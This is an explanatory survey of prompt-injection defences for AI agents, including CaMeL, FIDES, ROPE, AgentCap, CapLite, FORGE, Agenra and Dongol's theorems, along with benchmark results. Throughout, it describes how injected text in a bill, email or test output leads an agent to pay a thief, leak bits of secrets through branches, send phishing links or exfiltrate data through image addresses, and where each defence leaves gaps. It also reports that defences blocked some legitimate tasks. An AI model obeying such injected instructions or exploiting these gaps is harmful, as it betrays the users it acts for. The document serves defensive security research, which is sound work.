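1. The privileged model asks to read the file. The controller stores the text as $VAR1 and reports only that name.
2. The privileged model asks for the amount due in $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model looks up the electricity company in Alice's saved payees, which it can read because they are trusted.
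4. The privileged model proposes a payment of $VAR2 to that account, and the controller fills in the number.

The injected line in the file may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return text, which the privileged model never reads. An injected instruction therefore can't add a tool call. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, code can check that its answer is one of them and then show it to the privileged model.

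He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model removes the protection. The controller also displays the quarantined model's output to the user, so an attacker can still try to use injected text to persuade the user to copy private data to the attacker's website.

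The pattern has another weakness if Alice has no saved payee. The privileged model then has to get the account number, as well as the amount, from the quarantined model. The added line can make the quarantined model return the thief's number, and the controller will put it into the payment. The attacker can therefore choose who receives the payment that Alice decided to make.

### CaMeL's plan in code

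Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this weakness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. In their example, which Willison reproduces in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), a user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can add text to the notes can have the document sent to a different address.

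CaMeL keeps the two models and adds a record of where each value came from. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. For Alice's bill, the program might look like this:

```
bill = read_file("electricity_bill.txt")
amount = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", bill)
payee = find_saved_payee("electricity company")
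send_money(recipient=payee, amount=amount)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and attaches tags, which Debenedetti and colleagues call capabilities, to each variable. The tags can record where the data came from and who may read it. If the program derives one value from another, the new value inherits the old one's origin. Here, `amount` comes from the untrusted file and `payee` from the saved list. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the arguments' tags against that tool's policy. A policy that requires a trusted recipient would allow this payment.

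If Alice has no saved payee, the program must also get the account number from the bill, and the same policy would not let the payment through automatically. Willison describes a similar case with an email address. The system can send the message without asking if the user's policies already trust the address, and otherwise it can ask the user to approve the message. If the system asked Alice to approve the payment in the same way, she would see the account number and could compare it with an old bill.

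The quarantined model's job is easier than the planning model's, so a small model on Alice's own computer might be able to do it. The company that hosts the planning model would then never see her mail. But somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that requires ordinary users to think about security policies.

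### What FIDES hides from its planner

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, hides part of a tool result only if showing that part would raise the label of the planner's context. If an email's arrival time is trusted and its body is not, the planner sees the time and a variable name, such as `#read_emails_0.body`, in place of the body. The planner therefore sees more information than it would if the system hid every result.

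When the planner uses a variable as an argument, FIDES replaces the name with the stored content and keeps that content's label. In the bill example, the planner's context stays trusted, so the decision to pay has the label T, as does any argument the planner writes itself. The amount comes from a variable and has the label U. The engine can therefore check the decision and each argument separately. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a policy for a tool that sends messages could require a trusted recipient but accept text taken from a web search.

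How well this works depends on what the policy requires of each argument. One general policy in the FIDES paper requires every argument of a privileged action to be trusted, so it would block Alice's payment because the amount is untrusted. But according to the paper, the policies in its benchmark analysis do not check tool arguments. If this applies to payments too, FIDES would have the same weakness as the dual-model pattern and could send money to an account number that the quarantined model took from the altered bill.

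The planner sometimes has to know what a variable contains before it can choose the next step. FIDES gives it two tools for this:

- `inspect` copies the content into the planner's context. If the content is untrusted, the context becomes untrusted too, and the planner loses its privileged actions.
- `query_llm` puts a question about the content to a quarantined model and stores the answer in a new variable, which inherits the untrusted label.

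The design also lets the planner look at some untrusted answers without losing its privileges. It can require `query_llm` to return a fixed type of answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing output outside a specified format, enforces the type. The label records the type as well as the origin, and the types are ordered by how much information they can carry:

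yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text.

A policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source where it would reject free text. For example, a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner queries the quarantined model for whether there is such a request and reads the answer. If it is yes, the planner has the quarantined model put the details in a second variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

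An answer with *n* options carries at most log₂ *n* bits, which is too little for an injected instruction, but a single bit can matter. If Alice asks the agent to pay the bill only if it is overdue, anyone who can edit the file can decide whether she pays. The labels also don't record how many answers were used, because joining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label. Ten such answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, so a planner that asked enough questions could reconstruct an account number. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the planner they tested because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so their results are little evidence about this part of the design.

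They also define which tasks an agent can complete without its planner seeing any data. Let ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) be the set of action sequences that solve task *t* when the tools' data is *d*. The task is *data independent* if some sequence is in all these sets:

⋂_d ⟦*t*⟧(*d*) ≠ ∅.

Paying the amount on a bill to a saved payee is data independent because the same calls work whatever the amount is, but carrying out instructions in an email is not, because the calls depend on the instructions. Costa and colleagues classify 95% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks and 90% of its travel tasks as data independent, but only about 56% of its banking tasks and 57% of its Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

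Hiding data can also lead the planner to guess. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested PFI, another system that hides untrusted content, on a request to send keys to a person whose email address was in the inbox. PFI hid the address, so the planner made one up and sent the keys there. FIDES could make the same mistake. An address that the planner invents in a trusted context gets a trusted label, so a policy that checks only labels would allow the email.

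### ROPE's check on values

ROPE lets the agent run as usual and read untrusted text in full. Before any call that changes something or sends data out, ordinary code checks whether each sensitive argument came from an acceptable source. ROPE and MetaPermit are by different teams, although both lead authors are named Ma.

A source must have *integrity*, meaning that nobody can forge the origin of the value, and *authorization*, meaning that the user has approved that origin as a source for the task. A cryptographically signed advertisement has integrity but no authorization if the user never asked for it. Alice's bill has authorization because she told the agent to use the file, but it lacks integrity because other people may have written in it.

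Ma and colleagues accept three kinds of text as meeting both requirements:

- the user's request, along with identity details held by the platform, such as her own email address
- content from an authenticated source that the request names, such as emails from a particular verified sender
- protected fields in the user's own records, such as a log of her past transactions

ROPE labels text based on which tool returned it and the platform's record of who wrote it, never on its content. It treats a file or web page with no verified author as entirely untrusted. It can also label parts of the same result differently. In an order history, for example, it trusts the product numbers because they come from the platform, but not the descriptions, which sellers wrote.

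Before deployment, the developers list the sensitive arguments of each tool and give each one a default rule. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 draft this list, then reviewed it themselves. When a request arrives, a separate model call, the *router*, receives the request, the list and the user's account details, but no untrusted tool results. It identifies the sources the user named and can replace a default rule with one that suits the task. The rules then stay fixed until the task ends.

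| Rule | Values it accepts |
|---|---|
| PROMPT | Values in the request or the user's identity details |
| SOURCED | The same, plus values from a source named in the request |
| RECORD | The same as PROMPT, plus values in the user's own records |
| CONST or ONEOF | One value, or a set of values, that the router fixes from the request |
| EXPLICIT | None, unless the router fixes a target that the request names; meant for irreversible actions such as deleting a repository |
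| DEST | Any file path outside the stores for passwords and system files, unless the request names one |
| FREE | Any value |

The first three rules depend on origin. Let *A*(*m*) be the kinds of text that rule *m* accepts, and let *C*ₜ(*a*) be all the text of kind *a* that is available by step *t*. The rule then accepts the values

Admₜ(*m*) = {*v* : *v* occurs whole in some *c* ∈ *C*ₜ(*a*), with *a* ∈ *A*(*m*)}.

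Without the word "whole", a trusted mention of notevil.com would also allow evil.com. If an argument is a list, such as an email's recipients, every item must pass.

The router is a language model and may choose a rule that is too loose. A deployer can prevent it from loosening the defaults, so that its mistakes can only block calls. But then it can't relax a rule even when the user's request justifies that.

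If the electricity company's account number is in a protected field of Alice's records, the RECORD rule allows it and blocks the thief's. The records need protection too, or an injected instruction could make the agent save the thief's account in one step and pay it in the next. Ma and colleagues therefore require every value the agent writes into such a record to come from the platform or pass a rule at least as strict as the rules on that value's later uses.

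They also describe a test very close to Alice's case. The user asked the agent to get an electricity bill from a website and pay it by following the instructions on the bill. The agent proposed paying the account on the bill, but ROPE refused because the account number appeared nowhere else. As a result, the bill went unpaid even though there was no attack.

If the company emailed the bill from a verified address and Alice named the company in her request, ROPE could accept the account number under the SOURCED rule. This relies on the verified sender having written the text. If Alice named a colleague who had forwarded a stranger's email, the platform would have to separate the colleague's words from the stranger's.

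ROPE checks that a value appears in an accepted source, but not why the model chose it. An injected line could make the agent pay the wrong person from Alice's records, or pay the electricity company twice. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that injected text can still prompt an unwanted action with an accepted value. However, the agent can change its plan as it reads. In one test, a user asked it to follow the instructions in an email from John about a code repository. ROPE checked the sensitive arguments in the steps John described and allowed them, although no planner could have listed those steps in advance.

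### AgentCap's permits

In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) also let the model read untrusted text, but they require a short-lived signed permit for every tool call. They call these permits "capabilities", as in older security systems, whereas CaMeL uses the word for tags on data. Their policy engine, AgentCap, issues a permit only if the request meets seven conditions, one of which concerns the origin of sensitive arguments.

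The policy lists these arguments in a line called `bound_params`. The sample banking policy lists the recipient but not the amount, like the middle policy in the table at the start of this section. AgentCap tracks the values that appear in trusted and untrusted fields, and rejects a listed argument if its value appears only in untrusted ones. An account number that appears both on the bill and in Alice's request would pass. Whoever writes the policy decides in advance which fields are trusted, and AgentCap has nothing like ROPE's router to add a source that Alice names.

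If the payee appears only on the bill, AgentCap rejects the payment and returns the reason to the agent, so that the agent can try something else. The refusal also lowers a trust score that AgentCap keeps for each agent. By default, the score starts at 0.8, and each refusal multiplies it by 0.7. The sample policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for payments. With these settings, one refused payment would lower the score to 0.56, and the agent couldn't pay anyone until the score recovered. Each normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so recovery would take 79 normal outcomes. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao may have used other settings in their tests, but a deployer should check that one legitimate attempt to pay a bill doesn't stop the agent from paying the next.

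An attacker can still set any argument the policy doesn't list. A listed argument is also unsafe if its value arrives through a field that nobody labelled as untrusted. In the tests, each gap let some attacks succeed.

### CapLite's rules from tool descriptions

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) combines a planner that reads nothing untrusted with a check on values. It is designed for small language models, which often fail to write the programs or policies that other defences rely on. It uses fixed rules to derive its policy from each tool's name, description and list of arguments.

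CapLite treats tools with verbs such as "get" or "search" as reading tools, and those with verbs such as "send" or "pay" as writing tools. It refuses any tool it can't classify. Every argument of a writing tool, including amounts, is sensitive unless it is free text, a date or time, or a choice from fixed options. Web addresses are sensitive even in reading tools, because opening an address that an attacker chose can have an effect.

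CapLite handles a request in four stages:

1. A planner reads the request and the tool descriptions and commits to a list of writing calls, leaving placeholders for missing values.
2. A reader looks up information with reading tools only. It can adapt its searches to what it finds but can't change the list.
3. Code extracts candidate values from the results, and the model picks among them. For a sensitive argument, the candidates include only values that the request states.
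4. Code runs each writing call only if every sensitive argument exactly matches a value in the request or one that the user has confirmed.

CapLite restricts both which calls the agent can make and which arguments it can use. Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the planner could add calls that write data after reading tool results. Some attacks then succeeded because they needed only values that the user had stated. This is evidence that a system that checks arguments still needs to control who chooses the call.

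The drawback is that CapLite does not treat Alice's saved payees as a trusted source, because they reach the agent in a tool result. To avoid a confirmation request, she would have to type both the account number and the amount, which leaves little for the agent to do. CapLite does not protect dates in this way, so injected text could change the date of a payment that the agent schedules.

### When only the bill names the payee

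| Design | What the model that chooses the payment has read | What happens to a payee found only on the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-model pattern | The request and trusted data | The controller pays it without checking |
| CaMeL | The request | The system can ask Alice, if the policy requires a trusted payee |
| FIDES | The request, trusted data and variable names | The engine blocks it if the policy checks the payee, and otherwise pays it |
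| ROPE | Everything, including the bill | The code refuses it, unless the router has marked the payee as FREE |
| AgentCap | Everything, including the bill | The engine refuses it and tells the agent why |
| CapLite | The request | The code asks Alice to confirm it |

A check on origin can't distinguish the genuine account number from the thief's here, because both come from the same file. The system can refuse both or ask Alice for more information. If it asks her to confirm the account number, she needs something reliable to compare it with.

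### Message bodies and other free text

Code can check an account number against a list, but it can't check a summary of three emails this way, because the model composes the summary and its wording may not appear in any source. A policy that requires the text of a message to be trusted prevents the agent from sending a summary of a stranger's email, while a policy without that requirement lets the stranger influence what the message says. ROPE marks such arguments as FREE, and CapLite lets the model write them without restriction. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make their quarantined model return an empty summary, even if the planner works correctly.

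Ma and colleagues found a more harmful case in their tests. A user asked the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague. The article contained an instruction to send the colleague a phishing link, and the agent did so in a separate message before sending the summary. ROPE allowed the extra message because it checked only the recipient, whom the user had named, even though the attacker had decided on the call and written its text.

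The lists of permitted readers in CaMeL and FIDES can stop a message from carrying private data to someone who shouldn't see it, but not from misleading someone who is allowed to read it. Even a payment may have a free-text field, such as the payment reference. If the electricity company uses the reference to identify the customer, an attacker who changes it on Alice's bill could get her to pay for the attacker's electricity, even though the payee and amount are correct.

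For a coding agent, the contents of a source file are free text. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) limit which files each agent can change and which commands it can run, based on the user's request and the names of the project's files. They don't check where a file's new contents came from. In their example, the output of a test contains a false notice telling the agent to replace a security key in the source code. The attack fails because the agent that runs the tests has no permission to edit the code. If the notice reached an agent with permission to edit that file, the limits would not stop it from inserting the attacker's key.

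Free text can also gain a trusted origin when it passes from one person's agent to another's. Suppose an injected instruction makes Alice's agent include a thief's account number in an email sent from her verified address to a colleague. If the colleague asks their own agent to pay the account that Alice sent, ROPE could accept the number because it appears in a message from a source the colleague named.

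## What has been proved, and under which assumptions

A trusted-only condition is meant to keep untrusted text from affecting privileged actions. Security researchers call this kind of property *noninterference*, a term from a 1982 paper by Goguen and Meseguer. Write *x* for everything trusted that goes into a run, such as the developer's instructions and Alice's request, and *y* for everything untrusted. Let *P*(*x*, *y*) be the list of privileged actions the agent carries out, in order and with their arguments. Noninterference holds if

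*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*, *y*′) for all *x*, *y* and *y*′.

Language models also choose words at random, so the comparison uses the same random choices in both runs.

The whole-context rule achieves this. We can show this by comparing two runs, one with the genuine bill and one with the altered bill.

1. Until the agent reads something untrusted, the model has the same input in both runs, so it proposes the same calls and the engine makes the same decisions.
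2. The call that first fetches untrusted data is therefore the same call at the same step.
3. From then on, both contexts have the label U. A join with U never returns to T, so the engine denies every privileged call.

In both runs, privileged actions occur only before the first untrusted read, and these actions are identical. The argument holds even if the model obeys every injected instruction.

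Noninterference requires the tool to apply the untrusted label regardless of what data it returns. Suppose a mail tool instead labels messages by sender, and the policy trusts Alice's sister. If only her sister has written, the context stays trusted and a later payment goes through, but if a stranger has written too, the engine blocks the payment. A stranger can therefore stop Alice's payments by emailing her, which violates noninterference, although the stranger still can't add or change a payment.

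### Untrusted arguments and branches

Noninterference also fails if the policy lets the amount come from the bill, because a different bill leads to a different payment. A weaker property can still hold. Let *h* delete from each action the arguments that the policy allows untrusted data to fill. The policy then aims for

*h*(*P*(*x*, *y*)) = *h*(*P*(*x*, *y*′)).

For Alice's bill, this means the file can change the amount but not the payee or the number of payments. A planner that commits to its calls before anyone reads the file can satisfy this condition.

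Even the weaker property fails if the plan contains a branch, such as paying only if the bill is overdue. If Alice gives the payee and the amount herself, a check on arguments passes, but the file still determines whether the payment happens. This is an *implicit flow*, as opposed to an *explicit flow*, in which the program copies the data into the call.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows how a branch can leak a secret. An agent built on the dual-model pattern asks its quarantined model a question and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0 depending on the answer. Both numbers are public, so either message passes a check on the data it contains. But an injected instruction can make the answer depend on the user's private notes, and the attacker then learns one bit about them. CaMeL's strict mode, which also labels values with the conditions that control them, is designed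 to close this channel, but Dongol did not model that mode.

Costa and colleagues' guarantee for FIDES is weaker than noninterference for the same reason. They describe what a monitor with label tracking can enforce as a combination of *safety* and *explicit secrecy*. A safety property rules out some forbidden event, such as a payment from an untrusted context, and a single run is enough to show a violation. Explicit secrecy covers only whether the steps that the program executed copied data to the wrong place, not why the program took those steps.

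Costa and colleagues argue that this combination stops most practical prompt injections. FIDES also limits branching, except under policies that accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer.

### FORGE's guarantee

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, prove a property of a single run. Their system, FORGE, uses policies written in Datalog, a rule language developed for databases. A trusted-only rule for payments could look like this, where `:-` means "holds if":

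```
Tainted(e) :- UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, e'), Tainted(e').
Deny(a) :- Payment(a), Tainted(a).
```

The first two rules come from the paper, and the third adapts its rule on outgoing messages. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with an arrow from each event to any later event that may depend on it. A model's output depends on every message in its input, so for a single agent these rules amount to the whole-context rule.

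FORGE guarantees that if the policy derives a denial for an action, the action never executes. This requires two conditions:

- *Complete mediation*: FORGE intercepts every relevant action before it takes effect.
- *Faithful observation*: the facts that FORGE gives the policy correctly describe the events, their dependencies and the identities involved.

Datalog contributes a guarantee of its own. On a finite set of facts, the evaluation always ends and gives a single result.

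A missing arrow in the graph is more dangerous than an extra one because it hides an influence. An extra arrow can only make the policy above block more. Datalog also treats any fact it can't derive as false, so if nobody has marked Alice's file as untrusted input, the third rule doesn't apply to the payment. A cautious policy writer would treat every input as untrusted unless a fact marks it as trusted.

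The guarantee does not cover mistakes in the policy. FORGE can use a language model to translate ordinary English into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues give no guarantee for the translation. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the same limitation across recent policy systems, calling their runtime guarantees strong but conditional on a correct policy.

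### Agenra's verified core

In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) prove theorems about the code that makes access decisions. They wrote the core of their policy engine in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and the deployed engine runs the functions that the theorems describe.

In their main example, an agent has to extract the public fields of a private report, look up Alice's address and send her the result once. The theorems cover four parts of this task:

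- **Origin.** If the policy requires the message body to come from the `Sanitize` tool, the engine allows only a body that it can trace to that tool. Identical text from another tool fails the check.
- **Authority.** Every effect of an allowed call falls within both the user's permissions and the application's, and no permission exceeds its quota. If a permission uses an address discovered during the task, the address came from the lookup that the policy names.
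- **Confidentiality.** No message to the outside derives from a confidential source, unless the data passed through a trusted release step such as `Sanitize`.
- **Approval.** Each protected call uses up a one-time approval for exactly that call.

The second theorem's guarantee could protect Alice's payment. A policy could allow one payment, only to the account returned by a named lookup in her saved payees, which would block payment to the account in the altered file. But if somebody had tampered with the saved payees, the payment would go to the wrong account even though the engine followed the rule correctly.

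Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues say that their confidentiality result is not a noninterference theorem. It does not cover leaks through timing, hidden reads by a tool, or release steps that fail to remove secrets.

They also found a gap in their own sample policy. The policy requires the body to come from `Sanitize` but doesn't restrict what goes into `Sanitize`, so the agent can run the tool on an attacker's text and send Alice the result. A second rule that restricts the tool's input closes the gap. The origin theorem is true under both versions of the policy.

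The list of parts that Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues leave to trust is long:

- the Python code that translates policies, passes calls to Lean and runs the tools
- Lean's compiler and runtime
- the labels on data sources, and the effects and dependencies declared for each tool
- the scanners, release steps and human reviewers
- the structured version of the user's request from which the application builds the policy

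The proofs also assume that the agent makes one call at a time.

Another theorem concerns policy changes, which can block calls that the old policy allowed even when they broaden a permission. Suppose one permission allows a single deletion of file B, and a second allows a single deletion of file A. An administrator extends the first to cover either file. The engine uses the first permission that fits, so deleting A now uses up the permission needed for B. The agent can also delete A twice. Agenra can certify that a change preserves every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. Of 51 changes that the team wrote, it certified all 21 that preserved the required workflows and none of the 30 that didn't. Certification doesn't show that a change is safe. For example, raising the limit on sending the report from one to two preserves every workflow but also allows a second message.

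### Comparing an agent with one that ignores injections

The secrecy version of noninterference requires that nothing the attacker sees depends on the user's private data. This would rule out an assistant that Alice has told to send her availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. Dongol therefore compares the agent with a *reference agent* with the same plan and policy engine, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker using an injection can tell apart only those secrets that they could also tell apart with the reference agent.

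Let *O*(*s*, *y*) be what the attacker sees when the secret is *s* and the untrusted content is *y*, and let *R*(*s*, *y*) be the same for the reference agent. In simplified form, the condition is:

if *O*(*s*₁, *y*) ≠ *O*(*s*₂, *y*) for some *y*, then *R*(*s*₁, *y*′) ≠ *R*(*s*₂, *y*′) for some *y*′.

The reference agent may receive different content, *y*′. An injection that makes the assistant reveal Alice's availability is therefore acceptable, since a genuine meeting request would have revealed it too, but one that adds a password reset code is not.

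Dongol's main theorem is that any plan with a *fence* is relatively secure. When the agent first reads untrusted content, a fence permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call. In the proof, the reference agent waits whenever the real agent makes an injected call. The engine denies that call without any visible effect, so the two agents still look the same to the attacker. Dongol equates the fence with the trusted-action policy in FIDES when the label covers the whole context.

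If an agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then gives up its sending tool, an injected call can send the secret first. If the agent gives up the tool between the two reads, an injected call can still send anything already in the agent's memory before the tool is gone.

The theorem assumes that a planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. It also assumes that each injection can make only one call, and that the model obeys injections on a schedule set in advance, which can't depend on a secret or a refusal. The attacker can't control a tool's reply to a call, as the operator of a malicious search engine could. The theorem doesn't cover an ordinary agent whose model chooses every call, because without a fixed plan there is no reference agent to compare it with. The side-by-side argument for the whole-context rule does cover such an agent, but it is only a sketch.

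The definition also misses some serious leaks. Suppose the reference agent tells an attacker whether a guessed password is correct, and an injection makes the real agent send the whole password. The real agent still counts as relatively secure, because the attacker could have told any two passwords apart by guessing one of them. Dongol gives a stricter version that prevents the reference agent's input from depending on the secret, and the fence also satisfies this version.

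These results concern leaks. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) extends the comparison to actions. Roughly, an agent has *relative integrity* if the reference agent, given the same trusted inputs, could also carry out any sequence of actions that an attacker can cause. The fence also has this property.

Relative integrity would not protect Alice's money. In Dongol's example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice. An injection that adds a second payment violates relative integrity, but one that changes the payee does not, because the reference agent also pays whichever payee is listed on the invoice. According to Dongol, this weakness lies in the plan and has to be fixed there. Alice's plan, for example, could take the payee from her saved list.

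Like the whole-context rule, a fence blocks both the theft and the genuine payment. It still passes the comparison because the reference agent has the same fence and can't make the payment either. An engine that denied every call would also pass, so a deployer has to test separately whether the agent can do its job.

Dongol applied both definitions to small model agents:

| Defence | Adds no leaks | Adds no actions |
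|---|---|---|
| Revoke tools at the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Revoke them after reading an email and a secret | No | No |
| Allow web requests to one listed address only | Yes | No |
| User approves the next use of a tool | No | No |
| User approves the exact call | Yes | Yes |
| Dual-model pattern without labels | No | Yes |
| Dual-model pattern with labels | Yes | Yes |
| Spotlighting | No | No |

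Approving a tool fails as a defence because an injected call can use up Alice's approval before her own message goes out. Spotlighting fails because the theory assumes the attacker can choose how the model behaves, including making it ignore the markers. The result doesn't show how often real models ignore them.

Some of the positive results are also narrow. The result for the listed address covers only two specific attacks. A different injection could leak a bit by requesting either the listed address or a forbidden one, depending on a secret. Approval of the exact call can leak information through timing. The labelled dual-model agent adds no leaks only because its engine also blocks the honest reply.

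An agent can pass both tests and still be insecure. Dongol describes a support desk where a model decides whether an email contains the customer's credential. One injected email can make the model accept any customer and release their order details. The desk passes the test for leaks because the reference agent lets people check guesses, and it passes the test for actions because a real customer would get the same reply. Dongol's third property, *relative robustness*, requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions. The support desk fails this test. Comparing the credential in ordinary code fixes the problem.

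The proof assistant Isabelle/HOL checked the theorems in both papers. For the first paper, Dongol used Claude Code to help generate about 31,600 lines of theory and proof. A proof assistant can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions, but people still have to judge whether the definitions describe a real agent.

### The assumptions behind the theorems

All of these guarantees rely on four assumptions in some form. A deployer can check some of them much better than others.

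| Assumption | What a deployer can check |
|---|---|
| Every relevant call goes through the engine | Mostly checkable, by reviewing the code and blocking every other route to the tools and the network |
| Labels and recorded dependencies are correct | Partly checkable, by listing who can write to each source and testing how labels pass through storage and memory |
| Tools do only what they declare | Checkable for the deployer's own tools, but difficult for outside services |
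| The policy expresses what people meant | Not provable in general, though tests and automated analysis can find mistakes |

Complete mediation is the easiest to establish because it depends on the software's structure. An agent whose browser bypasses the engine doesn't have it. Labels require more judgment. Dongol points out that Alice's calendar isn't a trusted source if it accepts invitations from outsiders, even though it may look like her own data.

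Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues give an example in which somebody registered a batch tool without listing all its effects. The engine then allowed the tool to make a deletion that was not listed.

Policies are the hardest to check because the user's intention usually exists only in ordinary language. Datalog tools can find contradictory or redundant rules. Agenra can search a finite model of a task for forbidden sequences of calls, up to a chosen length, and for at least one useful sequence. Neither method can find a requirement that nobody wrote down.

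Some theorems need further conditions. Dongol assumes for the results on leaks that the attacker can't see refusals, which a deployer can check in error messages and public logs. An agent that starts a fresh session to regain its tools must also clear everything the model retains from untrusted content, including long-term memory.

### The agent's replies

A theorem about tool calls can be correct even when the agent's text replies cause harm. Dongol's work on leaks assumes that showing the user a reply has no effect the attacker can see. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot broke that assumption. An email made the assistant put the user's data into the web address of an image in its answer, and the user's software sent the data out when it fetched the image. A policy engine that checked only the assistant's tool calls would have missed this attack. Dongol models the image request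 as an action and finds that the attack passes relative integrity but fails relative security.

A deployer can prevent replies from loading images, but can't make the text of the replies independent of untrusted text. If *P*(*x*, *y*) included the reply, noninterference would require the agent to give Alice the same summary of her mail whatever the mail contained. The theorems therefore have to either leave out replies or allow untrusted text to influence them. If Alice copies a false account number from a reply into her next request, the number becomes part of *x*, and the engine can allow a payment to that account without violating the theorems.

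## Benchmark experiments on attacks stopped, tasks lost and privilege left open

A proof about a policy engine applies only if the labels and the policy are right. Experiments can show how often a working system stops attacks and how many legitimate tasks it causes to fail. They can also test whether an engine is needed, since a developer could instead write the policy into the model's instructions.

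### The same rule in the prompt and outside the model

*Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared these two options. The test used 507 tools, each in a domain such as payments, analytics or identity, and each agent's role allowed it to use tools from only one domain. Uppala wrote 200 requests designed to get an agent to use a tool from a forbidden domain. Some named the forbidden operation, some only implied it, some claimed special authority, and some began with a harmless request that led up to the forbidden one.

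Each model handled the requests in three set-ups. In the first, it saw the tools from both domains and no rule. In the second, the prompt listed the allowed tools and forbade all others. In the third, a proxy removed forbidden tools from the list before the model saw it, then checked each call before passing it to the tool. The table shows how often the model chose a forbidden tool.

| Model | No rule | Rule in the prompt | Rule enforced by the proxy |
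|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the proxy never offers a forbidden tool and rejects any call to one. The prompt results are more informative, because the same instruction almost solved the problem for Llama but did little for Qwen. A developer could not have predicted that difference from the models' general ability.

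These rates may be higher than in practice, because Uppala forced the models to call a tool for every request, so they could not refuse. In a separate test, the models could decline to make a call, and 100 of the requests could not be fulfilled with the allowed tools. With the rule in the prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5 made no call for 99% of these requests, Qwen for 35% and Llama for 13%. The two tests used different requests, so they are not directly comparable, but forcing a call probably contributed to Haiku's 11.5% rate.

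The proxy rejected none of the authorised calls that the models attempted. Of 140 legitimate requests, Llama succeeded on 82.1% with the proxy and 77.9% with the prompt, while Qwen succeeded on 48.6% with the proxy and 60.7% with the prompt. Uppala attributes such differences to the shorter list of tools the models saw.

The experiment supports enforcing rules outside the model, but it does not test origin labels. The proxy grants access based on the agent's role. Alice's agent needs the payment tool for its role, so the proxy would allow the theft in the bill example.

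### SEAgent's results

Ji and colleagues tested whether SEAgent's information-flow policies stop indirect injections. They compared it with an unprotected agent and with IsolateGPT, which gives each tool its own isolated model and uses a central model to plan the work. They report that, on AgentDojo, 39.14% of attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent, 0.82% against IsolateGPT and 0% against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack in their tests with poisoned databases and untrusted agents.

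On API-Bank, SEAgent's false positive rate, the share of legitimate tasks it wrongly blocked, was 0% for tasks with one or two tools and 5.13% for tasks with three or more. IsolateGPT's rate reached 20% on tasks with several tools.

The paper's main text doesn't report how many AgentDojo tasks SEAgent completes with its policies on and no attack present, even though the policies forbid some ordinary tasks, such as forwarding a summary of unread mail. API-Bank is probably an easier test, because some of its lookup tools are LOCAL and so aren't covered by the policy on injected tool results. This gap in coverage, which lets an altered local file cause a theft, may also help keep the false positive rate low.

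SEAgent also achieved up to 10.7% more user goals than the baseline on a benchmark with several agents, and used over 38% fewer tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). However, those runs did not include policy enforcement, so the gains don't show how the policies affect task completion or token use. The gains probably come from how SEAgent selects the earlier text that each agent receives.

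### Attack success and completed tasks

Most teams choose their own models for testing their defence, so scores from different papers are rarely comparable. The table below shows three sets of tests from 2026. Rows are comparable only within a set.

| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2026: AgentDojo v1.2.2, average of 15 open-weight models | None | 16.66% | 59.4% |
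| Same | Progent | 4.85% | 43.8% |
| Same | CaMeL | 0.14% | 24.9% |
| Same | CapLite | 0% | 28.1% |
| MetaPermit tests by Ma and colleagues, 2026: AgentDojo v1.2.2, Qwen3-235B | None | 21.5% | 64.7% under attack |
| Same | CaMeL | 0.6% | 67.1% under attack |
| Same | MetaPermit | 0% | 71.2% under attack |
| ROPE tests by Ma and colleagues, 2026: AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | None | 49.6% | 46.7% |
| Same | ROPE | 0.3% | 36.7% |

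The figures for completed tasks are benign utility, except in the MetaPermit rows, which give utility under attack. The MetaPermit paper reports most results by AgentDojo domain, so the table shows averages weighted by the number of tests. AgentDyn is a newer benchmark with 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. The agent often has to change its plan as it reads and follow instructions it finds along the way.

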